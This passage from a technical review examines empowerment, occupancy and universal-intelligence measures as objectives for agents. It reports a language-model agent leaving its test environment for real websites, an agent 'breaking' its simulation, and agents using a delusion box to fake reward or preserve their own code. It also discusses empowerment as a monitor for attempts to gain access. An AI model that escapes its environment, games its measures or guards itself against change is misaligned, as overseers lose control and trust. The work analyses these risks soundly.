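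The next test was the pole on a cart. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, gave the agent two actions, a push of 10 newtons to the left or to the right. They scored each state by its empowerment, working out how all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes would affect the pole's final angle. The controller then chose the push that led to the state with the higher score. It balanced the pole without being instructed to, five years before Entropica. If the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does and empowerment drops abruptly to zero, so the controller favours pushes that keep the pole from leaning that far.

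A pole that leans slightly and is swinging back towards the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits higher than an upright, motionless one. No series of pushes could bring the system into such a state and hold it there, so balancing was the best that the controller could sustain. As with the box, the choice of sensor contributed to the result. The score depended on the pole's angle, and an agent that sensed only the cart's position would probably have had little reason to keep the pole up.

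The same paper reports a small test with a robot dog, Sony's AIBO, which tilted its head at random while a distance sensor in the head took readings. The effect of a tilt on the reading depended on whether a book stood in front of the robot, so knowing about the book raised the robot's empowerment. The researchers wanted to see whether a robot could discover a category such as "book present" by searching for distinctions that increase its control.

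### Do organisms behave as if they wanted it?

Salge and colleagues' behavioural hypothesis is that organisms without a specific goal act as if maximising empowerment. They argue that evolution's only feedback is whether an animal survives and reproduces, which is too little information to shape a separate response to every situation. Pain is a general-purpose solution, since it lets an animal avoid fire without working out how burns would affect its chances of survival. Another could be a preference for having options, which would include an aversion to death because a dead animal's empowerment is zero.

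The hypothesis is hard to test. If an animal gives up options, that might be evidence against the hypothesis, or the animal might just have a specific goal at the time. Researchers need situations where they can be fairly sure the animal has no such goal.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, analysed how 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, an open-ended video game similar to Minecraft but simpler. The players had up to 20 minutes and saw no score or objective. The researchers used each player's record to estimate how much the next state of the game had depended on the chosen action, and added up the estimates over all states. Adults and children who scored higher on this measure also reached more of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe. Both groups scored higher than software that acted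 at random.

These results are compatible with the hypothesis but give it little support. Because the measure is a sum over states, a player who explores more has more states to add up, which probably explains some of the correlation with exploration. Also, programs that had learned to seek new information, with no reward for empowerment, ended up with more empowerment than the children did. High empowerment can therefore be a by-product of curiosity. Lidayan and colleagues note that their sample was small and that the figures depend on how they described the game's states. They didn't train an agent to seek empowerment because the calculation would have needed too much computing power.

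Choices between options are better evidence than totals. Lidayan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Brändle and colleagues, in which adults playing a game about combining elements tried to create elements that would increase the number of reactions available to them. This is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts, though the evidence comes from people playing one kind of game.

A related hypothesis is that natural selection tends to raise an organism's empowerment over the generations. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues used artificial evolution, with empowerment as the measure of fitness, to find the best sensors for an agent near a signal source. Up to 11 cells from the source, the winning sensors formed a compact cluster that roughly located it. From 12 cells onwards, they formed an arc that gave only its direction. The researchers hadn't programmed this switch,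 but they had selected for empowerment, so the experiment can't show whether nature does too. Salge and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which is to evolve agents for some other purpose and check whether their empowerment rises.

### Calculating and estimating empowerment

In a noisy world, sequences have overlapping results and counting cells is not enough. Researchers then use the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which finds the best distribution over action sequences by repeated correction. It begins by making all sequences equally likely. For each sequence a, it calculates how distinctive the results are:

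d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], summed over the sensor readings s.

Here p(s|a) is the probability of reading s after sequence a, and p(s) is its probability averaged over all sequences. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and repeats until they stop changing. Empowerment is the final average of d(a).

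On the open grid, one round is enough. The only sequence that reaches the cell two steps north gets a factor of 25, and each of the five that end at the start gets a factor of 5. After rescaling, all 13 cells are equally likely.

Empowerment is hard to calculate because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies that number by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. The calculation also has to be repeated for every state.

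One way to avoid trying every sequence is to sample them. In a world without noise, Salge and colleagues' 2014 method runs a random sample and counts the different outcomes. A sample of m sequences finds an outcome of probability p with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. On the two-step grid, 25 random tries would almost certainly find the starting cell, but would find the cell two steps north only about 64% of the time. Sampling therefore tends to underestimate empowerment, mainly because it misses outcomes that few sequences reach. Another method builds long sequences in stages, keeping only the few short sequences that add most to empowerment and continuing from where they end.

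Robots pose a further problem because their positions and forces vary continuously. Without noise, an agent could encode an unlimited amount of information in the decimal places of a single movement, so its empowerment would be infinite. Rounding the measurements makes empowerment finite but can create false differences between positions. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and reads its position to the nearest whole number. It seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a step from 1.5 can change the reading.

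The usual remedy is to assume that small changes in action have proportional effects, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that the agent has a limited amount of effort to spend. The empowerment is then

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P.

Each i is an independent direction in which the agent can change the outcome. σᵢ is the strength of the agent's effect in that direction relative to the noise, Pᵢ is the effort it applies in that direction, and P is the total effort available. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind and lets the designer select which parts of the future state count. The method is fast, but its results depend on the designer's choice of sensor, noise level and effort limit.

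Even with a faster computer, empowerment is a useful guide only for an agent with limited powers or limited foresight. In a connected maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other. Its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

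### Measuring language-model agents

The problem is extreme for language-model agents, which act by writing text and using software tools. They can write almost anything, and two differently worded pages may describe the same situation. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) developed a method called EELMA to address this. They hoped that empowerment could measure general ability without anyone having to design and mark tests.

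EELMA estimates what they call *effective* empowerment. This is the mutual information between the agent's next action and a later state, under the agent's actual behaviour, averaged over the states it visits:

E = average of log [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)].

EELMA's result describes what the agent does, not everything it could do, because the method doesn't search for the best way to choose actions. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state therefore scores zero, however good that action is, because knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the state. The method needs agents with many different goals, so that the same state leads to different actions on different runs.

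The software first converts observations and actions into short lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It then trains a neural network to pick out what the agent saw later from among decoys taken from other runs. The network does this once using only the present observation and once using both the observation and the action. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action helps to predict the future.

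Song and colleagues tested the method on text versions of a box-pushing grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlations between the estimates and the directly calculated values were between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means both put the states in the same order. Agents had more influence when they reasoned in writing before acting. Without this step, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and their performance fell too. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on the estimates for the grid, but in one comparison on the puzzle it cut the average estimate from 0.22 bits to 0.03, when the correct figure was about 0.30.

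They then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all models from 2024 or 2025, on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites. On three of the four sites, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with the agents' reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. Across all sites and models together, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

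The link is weaker for task completion alone. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, but GPT-4o-mini had slightly higher empowerment (0.42 bits against 0.39).

High empowerment failed to predict success in three cases, each for a different reason:

- On the shopping site, reward did not rise with empowerment. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already get around the site well enough, and that the hard part was reasoning about prices.
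- Qwen did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of 106 runs, it had left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Its actions had real and varied effects, but they were useless for the task.
- In the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, smaller models scored higher than larger ones. They invented invalid commands, and each command produced a different error message. All the models passed only 3–7% of these tasks. In the airline part, where they passed 28–34%, empowerment rose with the size of the model, as did reward.

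A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work helps explain these failures. It links higher empowerment to higher average reward, but it assumes, among other things, that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. Real tasks reward very few states, so an agent can control many outcomes that no customer wants, such as forty kinds of error message.

EELMA was more convincing at picking out important moments. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.09, although nothing in the test rewarded logging in. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows the size of the estimation error. Song and colleagues propose using jumps in the score to monitor agents for attempts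 to gain access or control, without listing every suspicious action beforehand.

### A measuring tool and an objective

Empowerment can be measured without changing an agent's behaviour, but an agent that has it as an objective tries to reach states where it is high. The two uses are easy to confuse because empowerment is defined as a maximum. Belikov points out that, because of this definition, nobody can literally maximise it. In practice, "empowerment maximisation" means training an agent to use as much of its available influence as possible, to move to states that offer more, or both.

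The pole controller shows how the two roles fit together. To score a state, it worked out the effects of every possible series of ten pushes, but it then made the push that led to the best score. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that standard controllers of this type keep these two ways of choosing actions separate, and proposes a method that combines them. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) makes empowerment the objective only at first, to prepare the agent for tasks it will learn later.

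Empowerment can be a good measure but a poor objective. If there is food in the corner of a grid, measuring the corner's empowerment as 2.58 bits is correct and harmless. But an agent that only maximises empowerment would avoid the corner, where it has fewer options, and never get the food. Salge and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable when the desired state is not a highly empowered one.

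In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani propose a compromise between empowerment and reward. They calculate the most empowerment an agent can have while still expecting at least a chosen amount of reward from its task. Raising the required reward leaves fewer acceptable plans, so committing to a goal can reduce the agent's options. They argue that keeping some options available is worth losing some reward when goals change often and without warning. The designer still has to specify the task and how much reward is enough.

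When empowerment is only a measure, someone monitoring the agent in the password test can treat the jump at the login page as a warning. If the objective were for the agent to increase its own empowerment, as opposed to a user's, the same jump would reward it for finding the password.

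## The maximum occupancy principle compared with the other two measures

An agent that maximises empowerment seeks situations where it could do many different things, but gains nothing by doing them. The maximum occupancy principle instead rewards the agent for taking varied actions and visiting varied states over its future. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) expressed this idea as a formula and tested it in simulations in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Their group, led by the neuroscientist Rubén Moreno-Bote in Barcelona, has since compared the principle with empowerment and other theories of motivation.

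### Reward as a means

The Barcelona group treats exploration as the aim of behaviour and reward as a means to it, which reverses most theories. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) describe a hierarchy with one permanent objective, such as varied activity, at the top. Below it are temporary drives such as thirst, and below those are goals such as walking to a nearby well. Drinking ends the thirst, but the objective remains and will produce other drives later. They argue that the top objective has to be permanent, because otherwise each goal would need a higher goal to explain why it was active, and so on for ever.

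They cite experiments in which rats explored mazes when they could have stayed in a home cage with free food, and in which zebrafish kept swimming although every place was equally rewarding. This behaviour fits both the principle and the conventional view. Exploration may have evolved because it helped animals find food, and the habit may persist even when food is free.

### The value function

At each step, the agent earns more for doing something less probable. An action that it takes with probability p earns log₂(1/p) bits, which is 3 bits for a one-in-eight choice and nothing for a certainty. The average of these earnings is the entropy of its actions. Unpredictable results earn bits in the same way. The value of a state s is the total that the agent can expect from there:

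V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ))], summed over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

H(A|sₜ) is the *action entropy*, the uncertainty about what the agent will do in its state at step t. H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the *next-state entropy*, the uncertainty about the next state that remains after the agent has acted, so it measures the contribution of chance. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. E is the average over all possible futures from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, which gives the agent a soft horizon of roughly 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

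Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that gives more credit to less probable paths, changes smoothly with probability and adds up over time. Adding up means that the entropy of a two-step path is the entropy of the first step plus the expected entropy of the second. Mutual information lacks this property. Suppose chance puts an agent on one of two floors, and it then presses the only button there. The mutual information between action and state is zero for each step alone but 1 bit for the whole path, because the floor can be inferred from the button. Because entropy adds up, a computer can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, without cutting off the future after a fixed number of steps.

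The formula has no term for survival, yet it makes the agent avoid death. In a dead end the agent can only stay put, so both entropies are zero forever and the value is zero. By contrast, an agent with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99 that can always choose between two safe actions earns 1 bit per step, or 100 bits in total after discounting. If this agent faced a single choice between returning to those safe actions and entering the dead end, the best policy would weight each option by 2 raised to the power of γ times the value of the state it leads to. This gives odds of 2⁹⁹ to 1 in favour of survival.

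This result depends on how the designer represents death. Kiefer points out that a real death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which raises entropy. A pure entropy maximiser should therefore seek death, unless its model already separates the agent from the world and rewards it only while it has actions to choose from. A small change to the formula also removes the incentive to stay alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues scored an agent by how close its choices came to an even spread over its available actions. A dead agent with one action then scores as well as a living one choosing evenly among nine. The simulated agent moved at random and soon died.

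### Variety and survival in simulations

In the first simulation, an occupancy agent moved around four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. It used a unit of energy with each step and died if it ran out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with an agent rewarded for staying alive and, very slightly, for eating. They had the rewarded agent act at random 45% of the time so that the two had similar lifespans. The occupancy agent still covered more ground. It visited every location unless meals were very small, while the rewarded agent mostly stayed near one food source. When its energy ran low, the occupancy agent went straight for food. Giving it a smaller energy store made it eat more often, much as a larger reward for food would have.

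In another simulation, a cat chased the agent, a mouse, around an obstacle. The mouse learned to lure the cat to one side and then run to the food. An occupancy-seeking mouse circled the obstacle about equally often in each direction, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

The group also ran tests with the pole on a cart, in which the agent died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track. The survival-rewarded agent and an empowerment-maximising agent both kept the pole close to upright. The occupancy agent constantly swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers call dancing.

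Variety alone is unsurprising, since the objective rewards it. The combination of variety with long survival is more impressive, because a random walker in the four rooms died before seeing much of them. In open space with no dangers or limits, the best occupancy policy is a random walk. The interesting behaviour comes from the walls, hunger and dead ends that the designers choose.

A simulated four-legged robot shows how much such choices can affect behaviour. It learned to stand, walk, jump and spin with no reward for any of these. But its episode ended if its body touched the ground, which counted as death, so training favoured staying upright. The interpretation is also newer than the training method. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, an established technique, adds a bonus for action entropy to the task reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their principle with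 β = 0 is the same formula with the task reward set to zero.

Most of their simulations set the second weight, β, to 0, but one compared β = 0 with β = 1. An agent shared a small arena with a randomly moving pet and could open or close a fence that confined the pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. This rose to nearly all the time with β = 1, because a free pet made the next state less predictable. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the formula would reward releasing a randomly rolling ball for the same reason, so the agent's behaviour doesn't seem to show concern for the pet.

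### Comparisons with active inference

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has built-in preferences about the states it should be in, such as a normal body temperature. The agent acts to minimise *expected free energy*, which combines risk (the gap between the states it predicts and the states it prefers) and ambiguity (how little its observations will tell it about the world). Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate the worry about this objective with a dark room that contains food, water and shelter, which someone who wanted only to stay in their preferred states would never leave.

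Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, found that agents using either of the older theories settled into a small set of states and actions. The 2024 paper adds a proof for active inference. A policy's expected free energy is an average over its actions, so mixing actions can't be better than always taking the best one, and is only as good when actions tie for best. The maximum occupancy principle rewards action entropy, so mixing actions can be worthwhile.

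Kiefer thinks this overstates the difference between the theories. Broader versions of active inference also reward keeping a variety of plans, so the proof does not cover them. The experiments also let the agents see the whole state, so the ambiguity term had no effect. In his view, the main remaining difference is that the condition for staying alive is an explicit preference in active inference, while in the occupancy principle it is implicit in how the world is divided into actions and states.

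In September 2026, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* extended the comparison to agents that can't see everything. Food sources stood in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and either could be empty. An agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. When it wasn't on a source, it tracked the probability that each was full, and these probabilities were part of its state. The occupancy formula otherwise stayed the same, with β = 0. The active inference agent had an adjustable level of randomness, which partly answers Kiefer's first objection.

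When the two agents had similar lifespans and made similarly random choices, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. The occupancy agent stood on a food source 26% of the time, and the active inference agent 41%. When its choices were much less random, the active inference agent hardly ever left one source. Staying there helped it survive for an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 when its choices were most random.

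These figures depend on the active inference agent's penalty for dying. Its stated preferences implied a penalty of about 1,382, but the experiment used 100 because at that value the agent both explored and avoided death. With the full penalty, it lived far longer and used much less of the grid. An active inference agent might also explore more in a world with more to learn, since the only uncertainty here was about the food.

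The same experiment included an empowerment agent, which stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the other source was eight steps away. The other two agents looked about 100 steps ahead. The researchers had to use a shorter horizon for the empowerment agent because empowerment takes so much computation to calculate. The agent may therefore have stayed near one source more because of its short horizon than because of a preference for control.

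### Three rooms

A case small enough to calculate by hand avoids these differences in horizon and penalty. Suppose that an agent can enter one of three rooms and counts only the next step:

- In room A, four actions lead to four different places.
- In room B, there is one action, which leads at random to one of eight equally likely places.
- Room C is a dead end.

In room A, an agent that chooses evenly has 2 bits of action entropy, and nothing is left to chance. In room B, it has no choice to make, but the next state has 3 bits of entropy. The scores in bits, with α = 1, are:

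| Room | Path entropy | Empowerment | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: four actions, four places | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: one action, eight random places | 3 | 0 | 3β |
| C: dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Path entropy counts chance, so it is highest in room B. Empowerment doesn't, so it is highest in room A and no higher in room B than in the dead end. Occupancy is highest in room A when β is less than 2/3 and in room B when β is more than 2/3. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the best policy depends only on the ratio of β to α, so a designer who picks that ratio is deciding how much weight the agent gives to chance.

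A negative β penalises the agent for chance outcomes, and both the 2024 paper and the 2026 review suggest this as an approximation to empowerment. The approximation is rough. With β = −1, room B scores −3, so the agent would choose the dead end over this random room, even though the two have equal empowerment.

Path entropy and occupancy give the same scores here when β = 1, but they can differ. If the four actions in room A were buttons that did nothing, empowerment would fall to zero, and so would path entropy if it counted only the places visited. Occupancy would still be 2 bits, because it counts variety in actions even when they have no effect.

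"More options" can therefore mean more varied outcomes, more control over outcomes, or more varied activity. An agent rewarded for varied outcomes would enter the random room. One rewarded for control would go to room A and could then stand still. One rewarded for varied activity would keep moving between room A's four places or keep pressing the useless buttons.

Looking further ahead changes some of these choices. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that every action there led to a random neighbouring square, agents with a higher β spent more time in it, while those with a higher γ spent less because they couldn't reliably reach food from inside. But looking ahead steers an agent away from noise only if the noise threatens its future. Moreno-Bote and colleagues concede that an occupancy maximiser in a casino with a giant roulette wheel and a vast number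 of possible bets would play for ever. If it could starve, it would presumably leave to eat and then resume playing.

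## Problems in specifying the objective

Agents that maximise path entropy, empowerment or occupancy can end up in different rooms, so a designer who wants an agent to keep its options open still has to pick a measure. Legg and Hutter's formal intelligence score might seem to avoid this choice because it measures intelligence directly, so the designer could tell the agent to raise its own score.

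### An agent that raises its own score

Legg and Hutter define the *universal intelligence* of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Each environment μ is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the measure favours agents that look for simple patterns first.

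IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score, because it plays one fairly complex game and does badly everywhere else. A crude learner that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

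Making the score an agent's only objective creates a circularity that the formula itself doesn't have. In the formula, each environment supplies its own rewards. An agent with this objective aims to be good at collecting rewards, but nothing in its own surroundings counts as a reward. If such an agent ran a town's flood defences, a flood would make no difference to its score, which depends on how its program would perform across all the environments in the sum. The flood would matter to the agent only if it threatened the agent's computer. The actions worth taking would be those that lead to a better program, such as rewriting its own code or getting faster hardware.

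A designer can't solve this by adding the score to the sum as another reward, because the sum includes only environments that a computer can run, and no computer can calculate the score. The obvious fix is to give the agent some other goal and use the score only to compare agents.

In practice, an agent told to raise its score would have to raise its result on some test instead. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter warn that an agent could do well on a finite sample of environments without being good at much else, just as, for any fixed set of randomness tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all.

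Even the true score doesn't guarantee the kind of ability people usually mean by intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an agent that uses a lookup table to copy what AIXI would do in every situation for the first k steps, then repeats one arbitrary action for ever. If later rewards count for less, a long enough table brings the agent's score arbitrarily close to AIXI's, although the agent can't learn or plan. This is an objection in principle only, because even with two possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps would need more than 10³⁰ entries.

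### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters little for measuring complexity alone, because translating programs from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But in the score, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand.

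For example, suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. An all-rounder that earns 0.2 in that environment and the full reward in the other two scores 0.475. On a machine where the three programs take 3, 2 and 1 bits, the specialist scores 0.125 and the all-rounder 0.775.

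In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) reports a more extreme result. For any single environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in that environment. The score could thus depend almost entirely on chess, for example. Almost every environment has a complexity above 100 bits, but even on an ordinary reference machine, performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score (*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, 2019).

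Leike and Hutter show that for any policy a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any policy can. They construct a machine that gives great weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first deviation. Unless it expected almost no reward from doing nothing, an AIXI built on this machine would also do nothing, and would never find out that acting would not have ended its rewards. With a different choice of policy, the same method produces an AIXI that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

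Researchers have looked for a natural reference machine that would rule out such tricks. One idea is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from a trusted machine, but someone must still choose the trusted machine. The test might also exclude few machines. If the rigged machine makes AIXI follow a given policy whenever AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, then by Leike and Hutter's figures it needs at most 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

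Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. This extra exploration makes its average performance approach the best possible, whatever the reference machine. But the agent has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the optimality standard by falling into a trap, because any behaviour counts as optimal once nothing better is possible.

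### Horizon, actions, sensors and world model

Option-maximising objectives don't need a reference machine, but the designer still makes choices that can reverse an agent's behaviour. The horizon is one of them. Suppose an agent stands between two doors, each of which locks behind it:

- The left door leads to a sealed room with four spots. The agent can reach any of them in one step, or stay where it is.
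- The right door leads to a landing, from which the agent can step into a hub. From the hub it can step into any of 14 rooms or back to the landing. It can also stay where it is.

Just inside the left door, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits however far ahead it looks. Just inside the right door, it is 1 bit for a one-step horizon, because the agent can reach only the landing and the hub. For a two-step horizon it is 4 bits, because the agent can also reach the 14 rooms. The agent therefore goes left if it looks one step ahead and right if it looks two steps ahead.

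Legg and Hutter describe a similar reversal with rewards. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next turn will rest.

Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix a horizon, because for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They considered a formula that makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, but settled on capping the total reward in each environment, so that the environment determines how far ahead the agent needs to look. This solution doesn't work for option-maximising agents, because their environments don't provide rewards. A very long horizon isn't a safe default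 either. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent that looked 100 steps ahead had no reason to prefer any cell to another.

The list of actions matters most for agents that maximise occupancy. Suppose such an agent can go left or right, and the two sides are equally good, so it goes each way half the time. If the designer lists "left, quickly" and "left, slowly" as separate actions with the same result, the agent chooses equally among the three actions and goes left two-thirds of the time. Empowerment doesn't change, because the extra action leads nowhere new. But empowerment depends heavily on sensors. Klyubin and colleagues found that their agent had a reason to approach a movable box only if it could see the box.

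The agent's model of the world can also change what it does, even if its objective stays the same. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simplified versions of AIXI in a small maze where one tile paid a reward three-quarters of the time. The agent could sense only the walls next to it and the rewards it received. In one version, the agent knew the layout and knew that only one tile paid, but had to find it. Once it found the tile, it stayed there. In the other version, the agent had to learn the layout and thought any unexplored tile might pay. It sometimes left a paying tile to look for a better one.

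There is no formula for choosing the agent's horizon, action list, sensors and model, so the designer has to decide. The best available precaution is to rerun the agent with different choices and rely only on behaviour that stays the same.

### Gaming the measure

An agent may also find a way to raise its score that the designer never intended. One example among option-maximising agents is Wissner-Gross's pogo-stick agent. He told io9 that in an early version of the balancing experiment, the agent could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a particular way. He likened the agent to an AI trying to escape from confinement.

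The story is an anecdote without measurements, and Wissner-Gross didn't explain what broke. A simulation error would be a simpler explanation than escape. Simulations calculate motion in small time steps, and repeated bouncing can build up errors until objects move in ways that real physics forbids. Such an error would add possible futures, and the program would count them like any others, so the agent wouldn't need to know it was inside a simulation. Kappen's objection that the published formula gives no force makes the story even harder to interpret.

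Noise more reliably traps agents that are rewarded for unpredictability. In an experiment in *AIXIjs* (2017), a tile next to the agent's starting position produced random sensor readings from a set so large that each was very improbable. Two agents that received more reward for less probable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. An agent that maximised path entropy would enter a room full of random outcomes for much the same reason.

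The error messages in Song and colleagues' 2026 customer-service tests are a measured example of a flaw that an agent could exploit. The models invented invalid commands, and training them on the empowerment score would have rewarded them for inventing more. Nobody had trained these models to increase their empowerment, so they weren't gaming an objective.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied gaming in its most general form. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. They then considered four kinds of ideal agent:

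- A reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum. If it would otherwise earn half the maximum on average, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- A goal-seeker feeds itself observations that make the goal look complete.
- A prediction-seeker feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone, because it can't learn much about the world from a program it wrote itself.

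*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs, although they are written formally.

An empowerment-maximiser that seeks control over its own sensor readings would have an especially strong incentive to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box, although they didn't consider this kind of agent. A robot with a screen fixed over its camera could draw any picture it chose and then see exactly that picture. No other situation could give it more empowerment through that camera, even though it could no longer see the world.

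Hibbard's fix is to calculate the objective from the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. A cleaning robot's score would then depend on the room its model describes, and a good model would include the screen over the camera. Similarly, measuring empowerment over the modelled world would remove the benefit of the screen. But the designer would have to write a procedure that picks out the relevant parts of a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

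Requiring agents to prove that a change to themselves is an improvement before making it doesn't solve the problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a self-improving program that rewrites its code only after proving that the new version will increase its utility, which the user can define in any way (Schmidhuber, 2006, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*). Ring and Orseau note that this would not stop an agent from using a delusion box. If the user defines utility as reward received, faking the reward does increase utility, so the proof would be correct.

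Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment could change. A reward-seeker that has already set its reward to the maximum can lose reward only if something alters its code. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is therefore the same as an agent's whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

### Having options without using them

An agent can also follow an option-maximising objective exactly as intended and still do nothing useful. Suppose a graduate has four job offers. Their empowerment over where they will work is 2 bits, and accepting a job for good reduces it to zero. Most people accept anyway because they want the job, but an empowerment-maximiser would accept only if the job led to enough further options, and it would treat those options in the same way. Because the objective sets no limit on how many options to collect, the agent never has a reason to use one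 for its own sake.

It also doesn't distinguish good options from bad ones, so a choice between four prison cells is worth 2 bits too. The maximum occupancy principle partly avoids the first difficulty because it rewards the agent for acting, but it also gives the agent no reason to prefer a good job to a prison cell if both allow equally varied activity.

An Othello program that Hibbard wrote in 1980 shows how counting options can be useful without becoming the final goal. The program scored each position using a weighted sum of board features, and it learned the weights from experience. A feature that had no effect on winning would end up with a weight of zero. The program improved greatly when Hibbard added, as a feature, the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and people playing against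 it often had only one or two legal moves.

More moves were valuable to this program only because they helped it win. Near the end of a game, it could give up all its remaining moves for a winning position, which it would have had no reason to do if its only objective had been the number of moves. The simplest fix for an agent that hoards options is therefore to give it a goal and let it learn how valuable its options are. But option-maximising objectives were meant to replace such a goal. Two other fixes try to do without one.

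### Rewarding knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau (2011) proposed rewarding an agent for learning about its world. The agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. Like AIXI, it starts with a list of all the programs that could be producing its observations and gives each a probability. It crosses off any program that predicts something that doesn't happen, and it chooses actions that should eliminate as much of the list as possible.

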